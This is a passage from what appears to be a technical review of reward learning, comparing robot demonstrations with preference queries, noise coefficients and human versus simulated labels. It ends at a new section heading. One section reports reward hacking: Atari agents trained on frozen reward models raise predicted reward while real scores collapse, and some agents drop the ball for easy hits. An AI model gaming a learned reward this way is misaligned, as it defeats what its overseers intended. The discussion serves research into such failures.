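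The measure of success may also have favoured explanations. The researchers listed four objectives but didn't tell participants how to trade them off. Without an explanation, participants had to decide whether, say, a tilted cup was worse than passing close to the laptop. If their decision differed from the researchers' reward function, normalised reward fell even though they had answered sincerely. With an explanation, they only had to pick the motion farther from the laptop, which the instructions had already told them to prefer. Someone teaching their own robot would want it to learn their own trade-offs.

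Some participants noticed this limitation. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another had "liked balancing" the features. Participants did not feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn (p = 0.113), and their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). The informed prior without an explanation had the worst average rank, though the robot learned more with it than with the standard prior. The questionnaire covered the queries, not the robot's final behaviour, so participants had little reason to rate a learner higher for learning well.

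People's attention also may not explain the whole effect. As Merker and colleagues describe their method, adding an explanation changes what the person reads, how the learner interprets the answers, and which queries have the highest information gain. The study switched all three on and off together. An additional condition, in which people read the explanation but the learner interpreted their answers in the usual way, would show how much reading the explanation contributed.

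### Asking for new demonstrations

The May 2026 study separated the words from the interpretation, though for demonstrations instead of queries. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught a real Franka arm the coffee task by guiding it by hand. The learner started from a fixed set of demonstrations in which one feature was underspecified, and asked for three more in one of three ways:

- It asked with no further information.
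- It first performed the task as it currently understood it.
- It named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it.

Each person tried all three kinds of request on two tasks. Naming the feature raised normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The other two lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016, so extra demonstrations without an explanation made the robot perform slightly worse. The difference between the kinds of request was significant (p < 0.001).

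However, the learner also processed these demonstrations differently. When it had named a feature, the calculation was based on the assumption that the person had attended mainly to that feature in the new demonstrations and mainly to the others in the original ones. Without this assumption, the same explained demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. The gain therefore depended heavily on how the learner processed the demonstrations, and the study didn't establish that explanations alone lead to more useful demonstrations. The same could be true of explained queries.

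The explanations changed what people did. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that after an explanation, participants said in 23 of 24 cases that they had emphasised the underspecified feature, compared with 15 of 24 after watching the robot. When the robot gave no information, they still said they had emphasised it in 20 of 24 cases, usually along with other features. People's reports of their own attention aren't very reliable, and the researchers had just reminded them of all four objectives. But the reports give little support to the assumption behind the simulated demonstrations, that people ignore a feature completely.

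Participants also interpreted the explanation differently. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but distances varied between people more than twice as much as when the robot gave no information, and about a quarter more than when people had watched the robot first. For the distance to the person, the variation was more than four times as large as with no information and about three times as large as after watching the robot. A preference query reduces this ambiguity because the robot provides both motions and the participant only has to say which is better.

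Naming the feature wasn't a clear favourite either. Five of the 12 participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no information. Those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete motion to repair. This fits the earlier finding by Habibian and colleagues that people want to see what the robot has already learned.

### Whether answering takes less effort than guiding

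The case for following up with queries depends on the assumption that answering them is easier than giving more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues checked this by comparing participants from the explanation conditions of their two studies. The 12 people in each group rated their workload on the six scales of the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Queries | Guided demonstrations | p |
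|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The difference in physical demand is large and unsurprising, since one group clicked buttons and the other moved a robot arm. It accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in overall workload. The rest is small and could easily be due to chance.

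Comparing separate groups gives weaker evidence than a within-subjects study, in which the same people try both methods. Someone who gives everything low ratings does so for both methods, so the habit cancels out. That correction is missing here, and the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. The group that answered queries averaged 23.8 years old and included nine women, while the other averaged 28.5 and included six.

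People in separate groups may also use the same scale differently. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, re-examine an experiment in which one group rated the size of the number 9 higher than another group rated the size of 221. The usual explanation is that each number brings different numbers to mind for comparison. Leong and colleagues instead attribute the result to the experiment's 1–10 scale and its instructions. On either account, the two groups' ratings didn't mean the same thing. Someone who has spent a session pushing a robot arm and someone who has spent it at a screen may likewise mean different things by an effort rating of 20.

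This probably doesn't matter for physical demand, where the gap is 28 points and has an obvious cause, but it matters much more for mental effort. Merker and colleagues accurately report that they found no evidence that queries increase cognitive workload, but their data don't rule out a sizable increase. Judging from the reported test, workload excluding physical demand could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points lower to about 9 points higher for queries. Within the query study, explanations reduced overall workload by 7 to 8 points, so the comparison between groups could miss an effect of that size.

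Answering queries that came without explanations had an average workload of about 25, slightly above the 24.2 for guided demonstrations with explanations. Whether the robot gives explanations may therefore matter as much to the person as whether it asks for a choice or a demonstration.

The groups also did different amounts of teaching before each workload rating. One answered 20 queries, and the other gave six demonstrations plus three for practice. A guided demonstration took about 17 seconds, so six took less than two minutes of guiding. Merker and colleagues didn't compare the time people spent or measure how many answers teach the robot as much as one more demonstration.

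## How noisy people are in each kind of feedback

How much weight a demonstration should get relative to an answer to a preference query depends on how reliably the person gives each. A reward learner represents this reliability with two rationality coefficients, β_D for demonstrations and β_Q for answers. When a demonstration and an answer support different rewards, the ratio of the coefficients largely determines which has more influence. Ghosal and colleagues argue that designers should measure these coefficients instead of guessing them. They tested this approach in simulation and with seven people.

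### What one bad demonstration costs

In the worked example near the start, a robot arm can take a direct, middle or wide path, and the person is either "hasty" or "careful". If a careful person fumbles the controls and demonstrates the direct path, the demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of "hasty" by exp(β_D). Each time the person then picks the wide path over the direct one, the odds in favour of "careful" grow by a factor of exp(β_Q). Cancelling the bad demonstration therefore takes β_D / β_Q correct answers.

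The table shows the probability that the learner assigns to the truth, "careful", after one demonstration and one correct answer. The person's real coefficients are 0.5 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, and the learner is given the coefficient for answers.

| Assumed β_D | Bad demonstration, correct answer | Good demonstration, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too low) | 71% | 75% |
| 0.5 (right) | 62% | 82% |
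| 5 (too high) | 2% | 99.8% |

Guessing too low does little harm. After a good demonstration, the learner's confidence is 75% instead of 82%, and it would choose the wide path either way. Guessing too high is much worse if the demonstration is bad, because the person then has to give five correct answers to bring the learner back to 50%. A person with a β_Q of 1 picks the wrong option 27% of the time on this query, and each wrong answer cancels a right one, so getting back to 50% would take about 11 queries on average.

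However, guessing low is not always safe in a combined learner. Trusting the answers too little gives the demonstration too much influence, just as trusting the demonstration too much does. If the designer sets β_D correctly at 0.5 but sets β_Q to 0.1 instead of 1, canceling the bad demonstration again takes five correct answers.

Another way to limit the damage is to assume a fixed rate of random errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. Under this model, even with a β_D of 5, slightly more than three correct answers would cancel the mistake in the demonstration above, instead of five. A strange demonstration could always be one of the random 10%, which limits how much any single demonstration can count.

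The journal paper on DemPref by Bıyık and colleagues uses a coefficient of 0.02 for demonstrations and, implicitly, 1 for choices, both set by hand. Ghosal and colleagues wrongly list it among papers that use one fixed coefficient for every kind of feedback. With these values, one answer in the three-path example would outweigh 49 bad demonstrations. The same values would have a different effect on a task with larger feature totals, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

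### Measuring noise with a known reward

The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of the coefficient and the reward, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward, a reward function known to both the person and the learner.

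Ghosal and colleagues tell the person which reward to pursue, then collect feedback. Only the coefficient is now unknown, and the software picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [β r(choice) − log Σ exp(β r(option))]

The outer sum runs over the person's choices, and the inner sum runs over the options available for each choice. Suppose a person answers 20 queries in which one option is always better by 1, and picks the better option 15 times. The best-fitting coefficient is the natural logarithm of 15/5, or about 1.1. If the person picks the better option all 20 times, there is no finite best fit, because raising the coefficient always improves the fit. A designer therefore needs to set an upper limit, or a short run of perfect answers will make the estimate far too high.

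In the simulations, the task was to walk across a 10-by-10 grid to a goal in the corner, with a reward or penalty for stepping on each of four colours. The researchers tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person sees the robot's planned path and picks the point where it should stop. Each simulated person gave five pieces of one kind of feedback for each of four random calibration rewards. The learner then received five more pieces of the same kind and had to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted coefficients had a mean error of about 0.05 or 0.06.

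These coefficients cannot be transferred to DemPref because it treats an entire trajectory as one choice, while Ghosal and colleagues treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each step. They model it this way because moves in their grid sometimes go wrong and nobody can choose a whole path in advance.

Calibration may not be necessary. Ghosal and colleagues note that a learner could estimate the coefficient while averaging over all the rewards a person might have. This is possible in their grid because every candidate reward vector has length 1, which fixes the scale. DemPref also allows shorter vectors, and shortening a vector changes the predictions in the same way as lowering the coefficient.

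### Fitted coefficients against a default of 1

The researchers compared learners that used the fitted coefficient, a default of 1, or the simulated person's true coefficient. When people were very noisy, the fitted coefficient led to significantly lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true one. When people were more reliable than the default implies, using the default made the learner's estimates of the reward weights less accurate but hardly affected the robot's regret.

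The more reliable the learner assumes a person to be, the more strongly a single mistake counts against the true reward. If the person's choice falls short of the best option by g, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂g) under the true reward, where β̂ is the reliability it assumes. For a shortfall of 1, the limit is 37% when β̂ is 1 and 0.7% when β̂ is 5.

Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that a low guess does no harm when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward then fits best whatever coefficient the learner assumes. The proof fails because it shows only that the choice is best under the true reward, when it needs to show that no other reward fits the choice better. For example, a hasty person who never makes mistakes, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, picks the direct path over the wide one, which is worse by 1. Under weights of 0.95 and 0.3,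 the wide path is worse by 1.3, so those weights fit the choice better at any positive coefficient. The evidence that low guesses are fairly safe comes from the simulations.

The Boltzmann formula assumes that mistakes are random, but people also make systematic ones. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models are too simple and that researchers need more realistic ones to design and evaluate their algorithms. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting the coefficient helps anyway, using simulated demonstrators with three biases:

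- Short-sighted demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards.
- Others concentrated on the most intense moment of a path.
- Optimists overestimated the chance that their moves would turn out well, and pessimists underestimated it.

Fitting the coefficient reduced regret when demonstrators were short-sighted or focused on intense moments, but not when they were optimistic. When demonstrators had both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. For optimists, the best-fitting coefficient varied much more between reward functions, so a value measured on one did not reliably fit another.

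A bias can also affect one kind of feedback and not another. Someone who misjudges how the robot will move plans bad demonstrations, but could still compare two finished paths well, because that doesn't require predicting the robot's motion. This is a good reason to use separate coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons.

### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because it is a choice among far more options. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that, when people are equally reliable at both, demonstrations are more informative only if that reliability is fairly high.

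The three-path example shows part of the reason. The middle path is equally good for a hasty and a careful person, so demonstrating it doesn't help distinguish them. A comparison between the direct and wide paths leaves out the middle path. With a coefficient of 0.5, people demonstrate the middle path 33% of the time, and a demonstration gives only two-thirds as much information on average as the comparison. With a coefficient of 5, they demonstrate it only 8% of the time, and a demonstration gives 92% as much information.

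The comparison is always more informative in this example because there is only one thing to learn. On a real task, the robot may not know whether the person cares most about speed, the laptop or the angle of the cup. A comparison about the laptop is wasted on someone who cares only about speed, but a reliable demonstrator will show what matters without being asked. In a small mathematical example by Ghosal and colleagues that includes both effects, comparisons were more informative below a coefficient of about 1, and demonstrations above it. That value depends on the number of possible concerns and uninformative options, so it is not a general threshold.

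A learner that chooses between kinds of feedback therefore uses the coefficients both to select which kind to request and to interpret what it receives. To separate the effects of these two uses, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated learners the correct coefficients for only one of them.

In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The default learner overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, so having the correct values was especially important for choosing what to request. In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were all between 0.1 and 1, with demonstrations the most reliable. The default learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, so the correct values were more important for interpreting the feedback than for choosing what to request.

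Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate a coefficient accurately to err on the low side. This advice makes sense for interpreting a single kind of feedback, but it is less helpful for choosing between kinds, because underrating the most reliable kind can lead the robot to ask for another.

### Whether demonstrations should come first

Ghosal and colleagues object to always starting with demonstrations. Their objection is compatible with the ordering theorem by Bıyık and colleagues, which assumes that the robot will use both demonstrations and preference queries.

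If a person has time for 10 interactions and is very bad at steering the arm, the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that 10 comparisons could teach the robot more than a single demonstration plus nine comparisons. The theorem doesn't rule this out. It still favours using the demonstration first if the robot is going to use it anyway, but a very noisy demonstration contains so little information that the order would hardly matter.

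The theorem also depends on the learner having the right coefficient, because it measures information using the learner's own model of the person. If β_D is too high, a demonstration can make the later queries worse. In the three-path example, a learner with a β_D of 5 assigns a 99.3% probability to the person being hasty after the bad demonstration. The information it expects from asking the person to choose between the direct and wide paths falls from 0.16 bits before the demonstration to about 0.004 bits afterwards. This question could correct the learner's mistake, but with so little expected information, the learner may ask about something else or stop asking. Asking this question before the demonstration would have avoided the problem.

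*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) let a simulated robot choose whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a good-or-bad verdict. On all three tasks where demonstrations were available, the robot requested one first and then switched immediately to preferences, with an occasional further demonstration on Lunar Lander. DemPref imposes nearly the same order.

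This result is consistent with the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, because INQUIRE assumed a very reliable teacher. It used a coefficient of 20 for every kind of feedback, and its simulated teacher demonstrated the best trajectory in a large random sample. Demonstrations should be most valuable under these conditions.

When Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned costs to the requests, the learner asked for more good-or-bad verdicts, and on one task it did so from the start. A demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a preference 10 and a verdict 5. But the learner divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration is penalized only 1.3 times as much as a preference, not twice as much. This ratio also depends on the units, and multiplying all the costs by 60, as in a switch from minutes to seconds, would lower it to 1.1. A designer who wants to spare people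 difficult demonstrations would need a stronger penalty.

INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref and than learners restricted to one kind of feedback. But its DemPref baseline always requested three demonstrations and chose queries by volume removal, though Palan and colleagues had recommended one demonstration and Bıyık and colleagues had shown that information gain works better than volume removal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much a flexible choice of feedback would improve an up-to-date DemPref.

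### Seven people in a coloured grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration with seven people aged 21 to 58, with an average age of 28. They do not say how they recruited the participants, who received $20 an hour for a study that took about 45 minutes. The task used the coloured grid from the simulations, with a bonus of 250 points for reaching the goal within 25 steps.

Each participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, five of each for each of five reward functions. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had participants steer with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw both paths and the number of steps spent on each colour.

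The researchers fitted the coefficients on four of the five reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on each function. With seven people, this gave 35 trials. The table compares the fitted coefficients with the default of 1.

| Feedback used by the learner | Result with fitted coefficients | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | lower regret | 0.02 |
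| Comparisons only | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | lower regret | 0.0001 |

Participants' comparisons were close to perfect, so correcting for noise made little difference. This matches the simulations, where the default did the most harm when people were very noisy. Ghosal and colleagues plot regret without stating the values and do not report the fitted coefficients, so it is unclear whether the gain was smaller than in simulation or how much noisier the demonstrations were than the comparisons. The 35 trials also come from only seven people.

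The third row of the table is the most relevant to combined learners, but no participant worked with a robot that decided what to ask for next. Everyone gave all their demonstrations before the first comparison, so the learner apparently chose afterwards from feedback that the researchers had already recorded. The researchers also do not report whether choosing between the two kinds of feedback worked better than comparisons alone. Comparisons alone might have done just as well, since they were nearly perfect and the demonstrations were deliberately difficult.

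The study also does not show that each kind of feedback needs its own coefficient. It compared separately fitted coefficients with a default of 1 for both, and no condition used a single fitted value for both. Some of the gain may come simply from replacing an arbitrary number with a measured one. It is unknown whether average coefficients from other people would have worked as well as each person's own.

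That question matters in practice because calibration takes a lot of effort. Each fit used 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons, whereas DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 answers per participant in its user study. Calibrating each person this thoroughly would take far longer than the teaching it is supposed to improve, unless the coefficients also apply to later tasks.

The noise estimates calibrated in the grid may not apply to people teaching a robot what they themselves want. Participants in the grid could look up the reward and count the points, but people teaching a robot have no reward table and may be unsure how much they care about each feature. Their comparisons will probably be noisier than the calibration suggests, in which case the learner would overestimate their reliability.

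### The controls matter as much as the kind of feedback

The grid study might suggest that comparing is generally easier than demonstrating, but a larger study found something different. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 72 online participants teach a lunar lander in four ways:

- They demonstrated a landing with the keyboard.
- They gave a landing a thumbs up or thumbs down.
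- They picked the better of two landings.
- They marked the best part of a landing with a slider.

Each person answered five questions of each type, in an order balanced across participants. People were significantly more confident in their demonstrations than in their choices between two landings (p < 0.01), and choosing took longer. Demonstrating was also the most popular method overall, followed by choosing. The slider did worst on nearly every measure.

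Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between demonstrating and choosing. The researchers also measured effort indirectly, by timing participants' reactions to a circle that changed colour. By this measure, demonstrating was more demanding than giving a thumbs up or down, but again did not differ significantly from choosing.

Koppol and colleagues did not score the landings or the choices against a known reward, so their study doesn't show which kind of feedback was more accurate. Confidence is an imperfect substitute for accuracy because people see whether a landing they demonstrate succeeds, but never find out whether they chose correctly between two clumsy ones. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that choosing is always easier for people. They also make it more plausible that one demonstration is a good start on Lunar Lander, where it reduced the number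 of queries DemPref's simulated users had to answer by 25.

The lander had only four actions and the grid needed four arrow keys, yet people struggled to demonstrate in the grid because the researchers had added time pressure and sliding. A designer therefore can't measure the noise in demonstrations once and reuse the number with different controls. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) proposes a coefficient that adds up contributions from the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training and other factors, which would let a learner adjust its estimate as it goes. But a sum implies that the difference in noise between demonstrations and comparisons is the same on every task, whereas a bad controller makes only the demonstrations noisier. The formula would need a separate term for each combination of feedback and controls.

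A low coefficient may also be caused by the learner rather than the person. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a 2018 paper on robots that lack some relevant features, estimates a coefficient for each correction. Twelve people pushed a robot arm carrying a cup, each time to change one feature, such as the cup's angle or its distance from the table. The researchers then calculated the coefficient for each push as if the robot knew about different sets of features. If a robot has no feature for the cup's angle, a deliberate push to straighten the cup looks like noise.

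A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), proposes using this estimate to decide whether the robot should learn from a correction. In Mehta and Losey's simulations, DemPref got worse with more answers when a feature was missing. The estimate could help with this problem by letting the learner give the answers less weight when its features explain them poorly.

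If the designer calibrates with a known reward built from the robot's own features, the calibration would miss the apparent noise that arises when people care about something those features leave out. The resulting coefficient measures how well people pursue goals that the robot can represent, so it will be too high for people with other goals.

One chapter of *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) extends INQUIRE and includes a user study. The chapter is about which form of reward function best matches how a teacher thinks about the task. In simulation, the form of the reward function changed how often the robot requested each kind of feedback, so a robot's choice between demonstrations and comparisons can depend on that form as well as on how noisy the person is.

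## Human labels in place of simulated ones in games and control tasks

The most direct way to test a gain measured with simulated answers is to keep the learner and the task the same and have people answer the queries instead of a program. Researchers seldom do this, and many never recruit anyone. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms with people other than themselves.

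An early exception was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents to play nine Atari games from demonstrations and comparisons, without access to the score. Their method received thousands of interactions in this experiment, but it did badly on a robot arm when Mehta and Losey gave it six per person.

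The agents are dated, but the games make it easy to compare human labels with simulated ones because the score can serve as the true reward. A program can label two clips of play by comparing the points earned in each, and a person can label the same kind of clips by watching them.

### How the agent learned

1. An expert game tester played between three and nine rounds of each game.
2. The agent practised imitating these recordings, then played by itself.
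3. The software cut the agent's play into clips of 1.7 seconds and showed random pairs to an annotator, who picked the better clip, called it a tie or said that the clips could not be compared.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score screen images so that the scores explained the annotator's choices under the Boltzmann formula.
5. The agent practised on the demonstrations again, then played on its own to earn as much reward from the model as possible.
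6. The annotator labelled clips of the new play, the reward model updated, and the cycle continued for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each.

In DemPref, a demonstration changes the learner's belief about the reward, whereas in the basic version of the Atari method it changes only how the agent plays. This still helps the annotator, because an agent that moves at random in a hard game almost never scores, so most pairs of its clips would show nothing happening. Another version of the Atari method is closer to DemPref because the software also created labels automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

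The researchers picked pairs at random. They had tried selecting pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, but this worked no better and slowed the updates. A neural network therefore doesn't always learn faster from informative queries than from random ones, although it did in Mehta and Losey's simulations.

### Real demonstrations with simulated answers

In most of the experiments, a person gave the demonstrations and a program answered the preference queries. The demonstrations were more realistic than those in the DemPref simulations, though a professional game tester is not a typical user.

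With simulated answers, demonstrations helped a great deal in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. That estimate includes the time spent demonstrating, which the DemPref query counts left out. At the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the recorded demonstrations for one game last 12 to 84 minutes.

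The agent improved significantly with a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single round of play, and did about as well with half of them as with all. Palan and colleagues recommended a single demonstration because extra ones made their learner worse on one task.

In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. The expert played fairly poorly, and training kept pushing the agent to imitate the expert even after the agent could play better. When the researchers gradually removed this pressure, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it depended on the demonstrations.

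Human annotators took part only in the version with demonstrations. The halving of human time therefore comes from simulated annotators, and the experiment can't show whether demonstrations reduce the number of labels needed by as much when people do the labeling.

### Human against simulated labels, game by game

The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, and ran the method with 6,800 human labels and with 3,400. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained on simulated labels.

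| Game | Result with human labels | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Better | Annotators probably rewarded useful steps towards scoring |
| Breakout, Pong | Clearly worse | Annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Annotators punished deaths, and the game is sensitive to labelling errors |
| Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Q\*bert, Seaquest | Similar | |

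Results with simulated labels were close to those with human labels in five games, worse in one and better in three. Planning from the simulation would also have meant collecting too few human labels. The agent mastered Pong with very few simulated labels, but with human labels it was still improving significantly between 3,400 and 6,800 labels.

The program labelled clips after every round of training, whereas people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds. The agent could therefore play for more than a million steps before a person saw what it was doing, and this delay may explain some of the gap.

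Ibarz and colleagues also compared the reward models by plotting each one's predicted reward against the points the agent earned. In Q\*bert, where the player colours tiles by jumping on them, the model trained on human labels did not distinguish clips with one new tile from clips with two. This hardly mattered, because its predictions agreed well with the score over longer stretches of play. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the predictions from human labels did not match the score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human labels, since the researchers compared the only available run with human labels to the best run with simulated ones.

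### A mistake or a different goal

When a person and the simulated annotator disagree about a pair of clips, the person may have made a mistake or may want something that the score leaves out. The score in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't penalise losing a life, but the human annotator did, and the agent became passive.

A sincere choice between two short clips can be a poor guide to what the annotator wants overall. A death is easy to see in a 1.7-second clip, but progress towards a distant key is not, so an annotator who wants both survival and progress may mostly teach survival, and the agent may learn to stand still. In Pong and Breakout, the agent sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. The annotators presumably never wanted this, though they may have sincerely preferred each clip that showed a hit. DemPref's queries are less prone to this problem because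 they show complete trajectories.

Annotators also tried to help the agent explore, despite the instruction to judge only outcomes, by favouring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The agent then learned to repeat those movements for their own sake and got stuck. The researchers had thought that human judgement might be an advantage in games that require a lot of exploration, but demonstrations guided exploration better.

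### What random errors can explain

Ibarz and colleagues put the contractors' error rate at 5% to 10%. They tested the effect of such errors by giving the program labels with various error rates. Rates like the contractors' had little effect in most games but greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, but probably very little of the results in Breakout and Pong.

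Montezuma's Revenge may be so sensitive because points are rare. Suppose only 200 of 6,800 pairs include a clip in which the agent scores. The other 6,600 should all be ties, so if the annotator wrongly picks a winner in 5% of them, the reward model receives 330 false preferences and at most 200 true ones.

The harm from labeling errors also depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose an annotator disagrees with the score on 340 of 6,800 labels, or 5%. If the disagreements are random, about 95% of the labels on every kind of comparison are still correct, and the reward model can learn the right order. If all 340 involve a death, the model learns a consistent rule about dying that conflicts with the score. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they identified mistakes. If they checked the labels against the score, their 5% to 10% error rate includes sincere disagreements as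 well as accidental errors.

The reward model's fixed 10% allowance for random answers, described earlier, also gave some protection against wrong labels. It limited how much a single wrong label could shift the odds between two reward functions to a factor of 19. Unlike the noise levels that Ghosal and colleagues fitted to each person, this allowance doesn't need to be measured.

### When the agent exploits the reward model

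A reward model trained on a few thousand labels will be wrong about some situations, and an agent trained to maximise its output may find them. To test this, the researchers took the reward model from their most successful simulated run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

No agent did significantly better with the finished reward model than with one that was still changing, even though one might expect the finished model to be easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse. The reward they collected from the model rose while their actual scores collapsed, a failure known as reward hacking.

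When labelling continues during training, the annotator sees the exploit once it becomes common and can mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and conclude that continued feedback effectively prevents it. Their human results make this less certain. The agent dropped the ball to get an easy hit even though people kept labelling throughout, and this also seems to be a way to collect reward without doing what the annotator wanted. Each clip lasted less than two seconds, so the annotator may have seen only the easy hit.

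### Ratings from eight people

More recent work with human and simulated labels did not use demonstrations. Kharyal and colleagues had people rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Their learner takes one clip from each rating category and adjusts its reward function until the predicted rewards put the clips in the same order as the ratings.

Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The researchers trained on 100 ratings per person for each task. With human ratings, their learner beat an earlier rating-based method on both tasks (p < 0.006), as it had with simulated ratings.

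The researchers also compared human ratings with simulated ones for the same learner. Simulated ratings led to slightly better performance, though the chart showing this covers only Reacher. The small gap is less reassuring because participants had received a ranked description of good and bad behaviour, which would bring their ratings closer to the programmed reward. The agents trained on human ratings also ended with an average return of −27.65 on Reacher, while the clips that people had rated averaged −13.27. If both figures measure the same thing, the agents did worse than the average clip they learned from, and the small gap may partly mean that neither kind of rating taught the task well.

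People often rated clips with nearly equal returns differently, which the simulated rater would not do. They also used from 4 to 12 rating categories. Kharyal and colleagues show mathematically that such variation need not matter, because their learner fits the average rating a clip would receive. It can still rank clips correctly unless worse clips get higher ratings on average. Scattered errors cancel out in that average, but a dislike that raters share for something the reward function ignores does not.

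### Preferring the lower score

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a rough reward function, the prior reward, and use preference answers to learn a correction to add to it. The prior reward can come from demonstrations, in which case the method combines the same two sources as DemPref, or from a formula written by hand or by a language model.

When a neural network learned a reward from demonstrations and was then retrained on preferences, the robot's success rate at pressing a button stalled at 20%. Keeping the same demonstration reward as a fixed prior and adding a separate correction raised the rate to 100%. Both the preferences and the demonstrations were simulated. A program answered the queries, and an agent that had already learned the task from its true reward provided the demonstrations.

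In another simulation, Cao and colleagues varied the kind of error in the answers. The table shows the success rate at pressing the button.

| Learner | Boltzmann errors | 10% of answers reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Prior written by hand | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |

The first column of results used a different base algorithm and less training, so only comparisons within a column are exact. Still, reversed answers, which can affect even pairs with an obvious winner, did far more damage than Boltzmann errors. Demonstrations also helped more when answers were reversed, adding about 30 percentage points at the 10% reversal rate, compared with 15 under Boltzmann errors. If real people make both kinds of mistake, simulations that include only Boltzmann errors could understate how much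 a good demonstration helps.

The study with people used a different task, opening a window, and a handwritten prior that rewarded the robot when its hand was close to the object. Five volunteers supplied 400 answers. With this prior, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with preferences alone. No version used demonstrations, and the researchers did not repeat this task with simulated answers.

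The volunteers' disagreement with the programmed reward is more revealing than the learning curves. The screen showed each clip's true score to help with close comparisons. Cao and colleagues describe one pair and report that "in comparisons of this kind" most labellers preferred the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect. They give no count, so it is unclear how common this was. But since these labellers could see both scores, they probably did not misread the clips. They seem to care about a quality the score doesn't measure, and a simulation would record their answers as mistakes.

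This disagreement was less harmful than the one in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that learns to avoid all danger can't finish the game. A robot can still open the window if it learns to move more gracefully. Measuring only task success would also miss any benefit of the human answers, since less clumsy motion doesn't raise the success rate.

### Robots that navigate around people

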